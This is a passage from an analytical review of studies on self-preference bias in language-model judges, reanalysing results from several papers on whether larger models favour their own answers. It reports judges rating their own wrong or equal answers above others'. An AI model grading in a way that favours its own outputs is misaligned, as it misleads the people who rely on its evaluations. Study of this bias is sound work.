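| Gemma 2 9B | 40.8 | −1.6 | 33.9 | −5.9 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 | 41.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1 | −1.5 | 53.9 | 2.8 | 50.1 | −0.4 |
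| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 | 45.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 | −2.8 | 60.0 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1 | 12.4 | 67.6 | 17.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 | 25.8 | 10.3 |

The control removes most of the measured bias. In mathematics, seven of the eleven judges have an excess below zero, so they favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than their own. But an upward trend remains on some benchmarks. On MMLU, the excess rises at every step in both families, from 2.8 points to 19.3 for Qwen and from −12.6 to 23.3 for Llama. On MATH500, Qwen's excess mostly rises, with a dip at 14 billion parameters, while all four Llama judges stay below zero. On code, the excess is almost zero for Qwen2.5 32B but clearly positive for the judges on either side of it.

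The largest judge has a higher excess than the smallest in all three families and on all three benchmarks, although in mathematics the gap is only one to three points for Llama and Gemma.

Size can't be the whole explanation, since the excess on MMLU is 16 points higher for Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3.1 70B.

Weak opponents don't explain the largest Qwen judge's excess either. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B showed a positive excess against all seven opponents, including 11.7 points against GPT-4o. In mathematics, its excess against GPT-4o was 23.0 points.

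### Two ways for the excess to grow

The excess is how often a judge favours its own wrong answers (the harmful rate) minus how often it favours other models' wrong answers, so it can grow because the first rate rises or because the second falls. The cause differs between model families. Between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, the harmful rate on MMLU rose from 18.7% to 65.4%, while the rate for other models' wrong answers rose only from about 31% to 42%.

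In the Qwen family, much of the growth in the excess comes from larger models judging other models' answers better. In mathematics, the harmful rate rose by only 6 points between 3 and 72 billion parameters, while the rate for other models' wrong answers fell from about 50% to 34%. On code, the harmful rate fell from 50.1% to 25.8%, but the excess still grew because the rate for other models' wrong code fell further, from about 50% to 16%. Qwen2.5 72B has the highest excess of any judge on code, but also one of the lowest harmful rates. Of the two Qwen models, the larger is still the better choice for judging code.

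The smallest Qwen judge is also a poor starting point for a trend, because its rates for its own and other models' wrong answers all lie between 48% and 54%. These are close to chance, so its excess is near zero. Some of the rise from 3 to 7 billion parameters may come from steadier verdicts, as with the raw rate. From 7 to 72 billion, the excess rises by about 11 points in mathematics, 9 on MMLU and 4 on code.

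Roytburg and colleagues offer a second argument that uncertainty drives much of the harmful rate. They measured the entropy of each vote, which is highest when a judge gives both answers a probability of 50% and zero when it is certain. Judges that were unsure when their own wrong answer was in the pair also tended to be unsure when a proxy's was, with a correlation of 0.85. This fits the idea that judges struggle with questions they failed, but it is weak evidence against bias. Entropy is the same whether a judge gives an answer 70% or 30%, so a judge could favour its own wrong answers and oppose a proxy's with the same entropy in both cases.

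### How the 89.6% was calculated

According to Roytburg and colleagues, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. For each judge and task, they report how far the excess is below the harmful rate, as a percentage of the harmful rate. For Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, the fall from 62.0 to 19.3 is a reduction of 68.9%. The 89.6% is probably an average of these reductions, since the plain average of 50 of them is 89.5%. These 50 include the 33 results above and others from reading comprehension, translation, truthfulness and open-ended questions. Adding the paper's four results on news summaries would raise the average to 93.5%.

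This average is hard to interpret as a share of bias. The reduction exceeds 100% whenever the excess is negative, which happens in 16 of the 50 results. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the reduction is 167.4%. No control can explain more than all of a bias, and capping the reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. A judge that chooses at random also adds a reduction of 100% to the average, although it had no self-preference to remove.

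On the ICML website, Roytburg and colleagues describe the 89.6% in two ways, neither of which matches an average of percentage reductions. In the abstract, they call it a share of "total self-preference probability mass", and in the plain-language summary, they call it the share of reported instances that lack the signature of real self-preference.

The average also hides the results most relevant to whether self-preference grows with model size and capability. Qwen2.5 72B's harmful rate fell by 63% in mathematics, 69% on MMLU and 60% on code, while the rates of most of the small judges fell almost to zero.

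Roytburg and colleagues also report that only 51% of the original findings remain statistically significant after the control. On the three benchmarks here, 16 of 33 results remain significant, with two in mathematics, seven on MMLU and seven on code. One or two of 33 tests would be significant by chance alone.

### Why the two studies report different raw rates

Before applying any control, Roytburg and colleagues found harmful rates for Qwen2.5 72B of 54.1% on MATH500 and 62.0% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues found much higher rates, 86.2% and 73.5%. Both studies used the same judge, benchmarks and opponents, so the difference probably comes mainly from how they measured the rate.

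One difference is how the papers weight opponents. Chen and colleagues weight each opponent equally. Roytburg and colleagues appear to pool the cases, which gives more weight to strong opponents such as GPT-4o, because they were right more often when the judge was wrong. Averaging Roytburg and colleagues' results for each opponent equally raises the rates to 65% and 67%. Weighting therefore explains about a third of the gap in mathematics and nearly half on MMLU.

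The studies also count votes differently. If a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 in both orders, Chen and colleagues record a full vote for itself, while Roytburg and colleagues record 0.6. Counting full votes raises the rate when a judge leans towards its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues can also only use questions that at least one other model got wrong. They have no mathematics result for Qwen2.5 72B against Phi-3.5, a pairing for which Chen and colleagues report 100%.

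These choices can reverse a trend. For the Qwen family on code, the harmful rate rises from 46.6% at 3 billion parameters to 62.7% at 72 billion in Chen and colleagues' study, but falls from 50.1% to 25.8% in Roytburg and colleagues'. The growth in the raw harmful rate is therefore less certain than Chen and colleagues' averages suggest, except on MMLU, where both studies find a higher rate in the largest Llama and Qwen judges than in the smallest.

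### Few errors, and different ones

Strong models are the judges that matter most, but they make few errors, so the estimates for them rest on little data. Roytburg and colleagues list only 20 incorrect examples for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics. Their *p*-values imply rough 95% intervals for the excess on MATH500 of about 10 to 30 points for Qwen2.5 72B and about −2 to 21 points for Qwen2.5 7B. These overlap too much to show that the larger judge has the higher excess. On MMLU, the difference between the 3B and 72B judges is too large to be a likely result of chance, but whether this is also true of the 7B and 72B judges can't be determined from the published figures.

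Even these intervals are uncertain, because it is unclear what the paper counts as an example. For the same judges on MMLU, it lists six to twelve times as many incorrect examples in a separate experiment where judges reasoned before voting. The t-test also tests only whether each judge's excess is above zero. Roytburg and colleagues say that larger models still show more self-preference, but they report no test of whether it grows with size.

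Strong and weak judges also get different questions wrong. The ones Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong are probably harder, on average, than the ones Qwen2.5 3B gets wrong. The subtraction adjusts for difficulty within each judge's set of questions, but not for the possibility that any judge would show a larger excess on harder questions. Comparing judges only on questions they all got wrong would remove this problem but leave even fewer examples.

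### Are the proxies good enough matches?

The proxies' answers must be wrong, but some may be more convincing than others. A strong model's wrong answer may contain one slip in an otherwise sound argument, while a weak model's may be obvious nonsense. The strongest judge in a set has mostly weaker proxies, so even a fair judge in that position might prefer its own wrong answers because they are better written. A fair judge that is the weakest in the set has mostly stronger proxies and might prefer their answers for the same reason. This alone could produce a negative excess in small judges and a positive one in large judges, which is roughly what the table shows.

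Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges with high win rates tended to have proxies with high win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. But the correlation could be this high even if the proxies were consistently weaker than the strongest judges. They also removed proxies from the judge's own family, which changed the average excess by only about 0.3 points.

The more informative checks use stricter matching. One required the proxy to reach the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. The other used only the two proxy models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in percentage points, averaged over the three benchmarks.

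| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.2 | −4.8 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.6 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.6 | −9.1 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −2.7 | −3.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
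| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

(The first column doesn't match the averages of the earlier results. For Qwen2.5 72B, those average 16.5 points, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Matching on accuracy shrinks the excess of the strongest judges. It falls from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the original trend therefore probably came from comparing strong models' errors with weaker models' errors. A faint upward trend remains. The 72B judge's excess is 8.5 points higher than the 3B judge's, but the standard error is about 4 points, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. The excess also changes sign for four of the eleven judges under at least one of the stricter rules.

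The trend is clearer when the proxies share the judge's wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen judges then have an excess of 8 to 14 points, while every other judge is below zero. The final answer is the same in both versions of the comparison, so the preference must come from how the models argue for it. These judges may favour their own way of writing, or they may write more persuasive defences of a wrong answer. Verdicts on the same pairs from equally capable judges of other families could distinguish between these explanations.

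## Why did one study find that larger judges favour themselves less?

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges favour themselves less than smaller ones do. They are a different team from Chen, Wei and colleagues, who ran the study with eleven judges. They tested judges mainly on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, but much of the disagreement with other studies comes from their measure, which counts a weak judge's random votes as self-preference.

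### A judge's win rate minus a panel's

The measure is the DBG score, short for the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" judge. The gold judge is a panel of three models from outside the test: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each member of the panel votes on the same pairs of answers as the judge, and the majority decides. Then

DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives those answers.

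If a judge chooses its own answer on 60% of questions and the panel chooses that answer on 50%, the score is +10 points.

Chen, Wang and colleagues drew 500 items each from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and WMT19. AlpacaEval contains everyday instructions, and the judges picked the more helpful answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the judges picked the more truthful answer. The WMT19 items were German news texts to translate into English. Two models answered each item, and each then judged the pair in both orders, replying only A or B. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over the two orders and gave a full win to the answer with the higher average.

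The study tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion, and Gemma 2 at 9 billion. It used a base version of each, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Some pairs matched models of similar size, and others matched a large model with a small one from the same family.

To check the panel, they asked people to judge 100 AlpacaEval items for each of three pairs. People gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 63% over Llama 3.1 8B, and the panel gave it 66%. For the other two pairs, people and the panel also agreed to within 3 points. The preprint by Chen, Wang and colleagues reports agreement on individual items only for the Llama pair, where people and the panel picked the same answer 74% of the time. Two voters choosing independently at win rates of 63% and 66% would agree 54% of the time. The panel is therefore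 a fair guide to win rates but less reliable on single verdicts, and no one checked it on answers from a model smaller than 8 billion parameters.

### The results by size and training

The table gives the DBG scores, in percentage points, for the pairs of unequal size.

| Larger and smaller judge | AlpacaEval: larger | AlpacaEval: smaller | TruthfulQA: larger | TruthfulQA: smaller | Translation: larger | Translation: smaller |
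|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, base | 0.4 | 21.6 | 5.2 | 24.1 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, base | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, instruct | 0.7 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 12.9 | −3.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, instruct | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

The smaller judge has the higher score in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Chen, Wang and colleagues also paired seven Qwen2.5 instruct models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval. The score was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model. They suggest that larger models follow instructions and judge quality better, and so assess answers more fairly. This explanation concerns judging skill, which a small judge could lack without having any particular preference for its own text.

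They also found that instruct models did not show more self-preference than base models. In their example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points on AlpacaEval when paired with the instruct version, which scored 0.2. The other families don't show a consistent effect of training. Of the five base-instruct pairs on AlpacaEval, the instruct model scored lower in only two. Both Qwen base models gave their own answers fewer wins than the panel did.

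### What a judge that votes at random would score

The DBG score subtracts the share of wins a judge's own answers deserve from the share the judge gives them, so a judge that picks at random can look biased. Such a judge picks its own answers 50% of the time. If they deserve to win only 8% of the time, its score is +42 points, close to the 41.7 that Qwen2.5 0.5B scored.

Chen, Wang and colleagues derive their score from a model of judging that leaves this possibility out. In their model, a judge sees the true gap in quality between the two answers, δ, and adds a bonus *b* to its own. It chooses its own answer with probability

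σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. An unbiased judge would choose the answer with probability σ(δ), so any difference between the two probabilities must come from *b*. But a weak judge may barely see the gap. Multiplying δ by a sensitivity β, which is 1 for a perceptive judge and 0 for one that can't tell the answers apart, gives

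σ(βδ + *b*).

A judge can then have a positive score even when *b* is zero. If the panel gives the judge's answers a win rate of 8%, δ is about −2.4. A judge with half the normal sensitivity would choose its own answer about 23% of the time, for a score of +15, and a judge with no sensitivity would score +42. If the win rate is 60% instead, half sensitivity gives −5 and no sensitivity gives −10.

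The chart for the Qwen series does not print the panel's win rates, but a later reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the rate for Qwen2.5 0.5B. They found that this judge gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8%. By the formula that splits bias into undeserved and unrecognised wins, its score of 41.7 then requires that the panel gave it between about 5% and 16% of the wins, however it judged its better answers. If it was at chance on those too, the panel's rate was about 8%. These figures are approximate because Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities, while the DBG score counts whole votes. The large score is therefore what one would expect from a judge that can't tell the answers apart, and Roytburg and colleagues describe such verdicts as effectively noise.

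The panel's win rate rises along the series, to 60.2% for Qwen2.5 32B and 54.5% for the 72B model. Their DBG scores are 2.6 and −2.2. (The paper's text attributes the 2.6 to the 72B model, but its table shows it belongs to the 32B model.) A judge that picked winners at random would score −4.5 if its own answers were as good as the 72B model's. So when a judge's answers and its rival's are about equally good, a score near zero doesn't show that the judge is fair.

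The way the researchers count votes adds to the problem. They count a full win when a judge gives its own answer an average probability of just 50.1%, so tiny differences can decide the score of a judge whose probabilities are close to 50%. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that whole votes are a good approximation when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which isn't the case for the smallest judges.

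### Does the decline survive in evenly matched pairs?

Pairing models of unequal size creates the same distortion. On average, the panel gave the larger model about 70% of the wins. If both judges voted at random on 40% of the questions and agreed with the panel on the rest, the smaller judge would score +8 and the larger −8.

Pairs of judges of similar size give a fairer test. One judge's deserved wins are the other's deserved losses, so if both judges are equally noisy, random voting raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. Averaging the two scores then removes the effect. The table shows these averages for the Llama and Qwen judges, taken over the three tasks.

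| Judges | Opponent of a different size | Opponent of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 7B and 8B, base | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| 70B and 72B, base | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 7B and 8B, instruct | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| 70B and 72B, instruct | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The difference between small and large judges falls from 9.9 points to 0.9 among base models, but only from 9.0 to 6.3 among instruct models. Random voting therefore explains much of the reported decline but probably not all of it.

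Some individual results also rule out random voting as the whole explanation for small judges. Llama 3.1 8B instruct chose its own AlpacaEval answers over Gemma 2 9B's 61.0% of the time, while the panel chose them 48.6% of the time. Random voting alone would not push the judge's rate past 50%. The judge may favour its own text, or it may give more weight than the panel does to some quality of its answers, such as their level of detail. Like the harmful rate, the DBG score can't separate these explanations.

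Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus. Each changed its verdict on more than 45% of AlpacaEval items when the order of the two answers was swapped. On the remaining items, Claude chose its own answer 96.6% of the time. The panel chose Claude's answer 88.0% of the time, but that rate covers all the items, including the close ones on which Claude was inconsistent, so part of the gap may come from comparing different questions.

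### The same data with a proxy control

Roytburg and colleagues applied their proxy control to the answers and panel verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues released. They used the panel's verdicts, rather than an answer key, to determine which answers were inferior.

The table gives the AlpacaEval results for Qwen2.5 judges facing Llama 3.1 70B instruct. The rate for other models' answers is the harmful rate minus the excess.

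| Judge | Chooses its own inferior answer (%) | Chooses others' inferior answers (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

As on code, the harmful rate falls with size while the excess grows, because larger Qwen judges improve more at rejecting other models' inferior answers than at rejecting their own. From 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the harmful rate falls by about 28 points, while the rate for other models' answers falls by about 40. Both studies can be right about these judges, because the DBG score reflects how far a judge departs from the panel overall, while the excess is how much worse the judge does when the inferior answer is its own.

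This resolves most of the contradiction, but it doesn't mean the smallest judges are fair. A judge that can't tell two answers apart can't favour its own, so an excess near zero is almost inevitable at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Of these models, the 32B is still the best choice for grading answers, because it chooses its own inferior answer less than half as often as the 0.5B model and is far better at judging other models' work.

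Qwen2.5 32B's low DBG score also hides errors that partly cancel. The model lost to Llama on 39.8% of items according to the panel. With a harmful rate of 22.3%, it claimed about 9 points of undeserved wins. Its DBG score of 2.6 implies that it also gave away about 6 points of wins it deserved. (This again mixes probabilities and whole votes.)

### Narrow losses and clear losses

As on the benchmarks with answer keys, the excess could grow because most of the strongest judges' proxies are weaker than the judges themselves. The matching is even less precise on open-ended tasks, because narrow and bad losses count the same in the majority verdict.

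This could account for the whole excess, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fair judge chooses narrow losers 40% of the time and clear losers 5% of the time. If half of its own losses are narrow, it chooses its own losing answers 22.5% of the time. If only 15% of the proxies' losses are narrow, it chooses their losing answers about 10.3% of the time. The excess is about 12 points, almost the same as Qwen2.5 32B's, even though this judge ignores who wrote the answers.

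For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the agreement rates between panel members reported by Chen, Wang and colleagues imply that the panel split two to one on about 24% of items. People might have reversed some of those verdicts, so a judge that chooses its own "inferior" answer in such a case may be correct. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that proxies are harder to match on subjective tasks. A better control would also match them by the panel's margin, so that the proxy for an answer that lost two to one had also lost two to one.

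The statistical tests don't settle this, because they check whether the result could be due to chance, not whether it could be due to unequal quality. The sample sizes are also hard to interpret. Roytburg and colleagues list 1,476 inferior examples for Qwen2.5 0.5B against a single opponent, but Chen, Wang and colleagues used only 500 AlpacaEval items. If the same item counts several times, the *p*-values are too small.

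### Open-ended tasks at a fixed size

For translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues tested only judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their results cannot show the effect of size, but they do allow a comparison between tasks. Each cell gives the harmful rate in percent, followed by the excess in points.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6; 4.9 | 38.4; 11.7 | 31.0; 3.1 |
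| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1; 6.8 | 37.6; 9.1 | 42.4; 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5; 22.9 | 28.9; 12.3 | 23.3; 8.1 |

All nine excesses are positive and statistically significant. On mathematics, MMLU and code, the same Llama and Gemma judges had excesses that were near zero or negative. This fits the idea that judges favour their own answers more when quality is partly a matter of taste, though the looser matching on open-ended tasks could also raise the excess.

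A judge's model family can matter more than its size. Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 21.9 points against Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, while Qwen2.5 7B had one of 8.6. The difference between these two similarly sized judges is larger than the rise in excess across the Qwen series from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Separating sensitivity from self-bias

Spiliopoulou and colleagues include a separate term in their statistical model for a judge's sensitivity to quality, which the DBG score leaves out. The self term then measures only the extra points a judge gives its own answers over other models' answers with the same human rating. A judge that scores at random would have zero for both terms, so it would not appear to favour itself even if its own answers were terrible.

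They collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models: three versions of Claude, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then rated the same answers one at a time, explaining their reasoning before each score.

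GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self terms. The two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative one, largely because it marked down its own answers for faithfulness to the source text. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so an effect this small could change which ranks higher.

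The Claude and Llama results suggest that self-bias grows with capability, since the weakest judge in each family has a lower self term than the strongest. The GPT results fit this pattern less well, because the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo also favours itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did not test for a trend by size or capability, and the sizes of the Claude and GPT models are not public.

Errors in the human ratings could also produce part of the pattern. If people's scores capture quality imperfectly, the model can't fully adjust for a strong judge's better answers, and some of their advantage ends up in the self term. The spurious amount is approximately

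(1 − reliability of the human scores) × sensitivity × true gap in quality.

With an invented reliability of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.05, this comes to 0.02, as large as the reported effects. If a judge's answers are worse than the others', the gap and the spurious self term are both negative, which could help explain the result for Llama 3 8B. The risk is real because agreement among the raters was low after correction for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time.

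When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves. Removing the weakest models' answers shrank the self terms slightly for every judge, but they remained significant for those two. Imperfect ratings also can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, had a positive self term.

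## Does the trend appear in the models of 2025 and 2026?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models released in 2024. Three studies from 2026 tested newer judges. Yang and colleagues tested the most judges and found no steady rise in self-preference with size or capability. Some strong judges favoured their own answers and others avoided them. In the other two studies, OpenAI's models showed the highest self-preference, which could reflect their capability or something particular to OpenAI.

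### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of equally good answers. They had 20 models answer the same 100 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity on a scale from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same instruction counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both explained how to clean a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

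Each judge compared its own answers with the equal ones by other models, replying with a single letter. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. To get a baseline, the researchers also showed it pairs of equal answers by two other models and named one answer in each pair as the target. Then

bias = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing the target.

They tested judging skill separately, using 100 pairs per judge, each with scores at least 2.5 points apart. The table gives bias in percentage points and the other results as percentages.

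| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Chooses own answer | Chooses target | Bias | Accuracy on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 560 | 74.1 | 43.4 | 30.7 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 59.8 | 41.8 | 18.1 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 56.8 | 41.6 | 15.2 | 81 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 235 | 47.6 | 35.2 | 12.4 | 85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | undisclosed | 49.9 | 39.9 | 10.0 | 85 |
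| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 51.0 | 41.5 | 9.5 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 50.4 | 41.5 | 9.0 | 86 |
| Grok 4 Fast | undisclosed | 37.3 | 33.7 | 3.5 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 671 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 2.4 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 51 |
| Kimi Linear | 48 | 31.4 | 35.7 | −4.3 | 85 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 3.0 | 8.2 | −5.2 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 2.0 | 8.0 | −6.0 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 0.8 | 10.5 | −9.7 | 55 |
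| Kimi K2 Thinking | undisclosed | 0.7 | 10.8 | −10.2 | 51 |
| Kimi-Dev | 72 | 12.5 | 24.2 | −11.7 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 | 84 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 80 | 23.6 | 38.8 | −15.2 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 | 84 |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. LongCat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured its own answers most (95% interval 25.9 to 35.0 points), and Claude favoured its own least (−27.0 to −18.3).

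### Families that move in different directions

In the Gemma 3 family, the bias falls slightly between 12 and 27 billion parameters, from 18.1 points to 15.2. In the Llama 3 series, it falls from near zero at 3 billion to −15.1 points at 70 billion. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are the same size, but their biases are 2.4 and 22.6 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a general law that self-preference grows with size.

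The fall in the Llama series is partly an effect of the counting rule. Llama 3.2 3B picked the target in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, so its rate for its own answer could be at most 0.7 percentage points lower. The ratio of the two rates allows for this better than the difference between them. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answer a quarter as often as the target, compared with 44% as often for Llama 3.3 70B. By this measure, the 8B judge avoids its own answers most, rather than the 70B judge.

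Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference also varies greatly with the task and the measure. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, it had an excess of 23.3 points in its own favour on MMLU, but here, on everyday instructions, it has a bias of 15.1 points against itself.

Yang and colleagues describe the relation between capability and self-preference bias (SPB) in three ways. They write in the introduction that stronger capabilities are "often associated with larger SPB", in the abstract that capabilities are often uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with low bias, and in the results that answer quality has no significant correlation with bias. The published figures fit the last description best. The correlation between bias and accuracy on clear-cut pairs is about 0.17 across the 20 judges, and the rank correlation between bias and total parameters is about 0.23 across the 16 judges of known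 size. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but 20 judges are too few to rule out a moderate relation, since the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.57.

The researchers also sort the judges into four types, using cut-offs of 80% accuracy and 8 points of bias in either direction.

- "Machiavellian Judges" are accurate but favour themselves. There are six, including LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2.
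- "Objective Judges" are accurate and have little bias. The three are DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear.
- "Blindly Biased Judges" are accurate but favour other models' answers. There are four, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- "Incompetent Randomizers" fall below 80% accuracy, whatever their bias. There are seven.

The first name suggests a strategy, which vote counts can't show. The cut-offs are also too fine for the data. With 100 pairs, accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, yet Gemma 3 12B (78%) and Gemma 3 27B (81%) fall into different types. The sorting is still useful because it shows that judges equally good at telling strong answers from weak ones can lean in opposite directions when the answers are close.

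### Judges that kept picking the same letter

Some of the lowest rates probably don't measure preference. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer in both orders 25% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did so in only 0.7% of pairs, so it must nearly always have given the same letter regardless of which answer had that letter. Its 51% accuracy on clear-cut pairs is consistent with this.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking have similar rates, but both are large reasoning models that seem unlikely to judge clear-cut pairs far worse than Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told judges to output only one letter. The same results would appear if a model's reasoning exceeded the output limit and the software then recorded a default letter, or if the model had a strong position bias. The published rates can't distinguish between these two explanations.

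GLM-4.5-Air has a different problem. It picked the target in both orders in 41.5% of near-equal pairs, which a judge choosing only by position could not do, but it was right on only 52% of the clear-cut pairs. A judge that consistent on near-equal answers should do better than chance when one answer is much better, so I doubt that both figures are right.

Yang and colleagues report a significant bias in 17 of 20 judges, but that count includes the seven low-accuracy judges, whose bias figures they call "practically meaningless". Of the other 13 judges, 11 have a significant bias, six in their own favour and five against themselves, so the split in direction doesn't depend on the doubtful results.

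The breakdown by type of task is less reliable because two tables disagree. On text generation, Gemma 3 27B has a bias of −12 points in one table and +11.7 in the other, and Qwen3-235B Thinking has 86 in one and 33.6 in the other. Both tables are also inconsistent with Qwen3-235B Thinking's overall bias of 12.4 points, since they put it above 33 on each of three task types that make up 86 of the 100 tasks.

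### A baseline that leaves taste in

Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, such as a taste for long answers or a certain style. Their formula can't do this. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If a judge steadily prefers one of the two, it picks the target in one case and not in the other. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its taste. (This is approximate, because the published counts are small enough to suggest that the researchers used only a sample of the pairs.)

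If most judges favor LongCat's style more than the two raters do, they would choose its answers over others with the same score, and LongCat would do the same without any special preference for its own text. Claude's negative bias could likewise mean that most judges favor its answers less than the raters do. Counting how often the other judges chose LongCat's answer from the same pairs would give a baseline that removes the effect of shared taste.

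The paired answers may not be equal in quality either. The two raters' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Like the imperfect human ratings in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, such errors would make strong judges appear to favour themselves. Because this should help create a trend with capability, the lack of a clear trend is more informative.

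The margin matters little for the two extreme judges. Widening it from 0 to 0.75 reduced LongCat's bias from 33.6 points to 26.6 and left Claude's between −19.6 and −22.8.

Another gap is family preference, a judge's preference for answers from other models in its family. The researchers meant to exclude the raters' families, but Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both come from Google. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate family preference from a judge's preference for its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference by using judges that never score their own answers.

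### Checking one answer against one criterion

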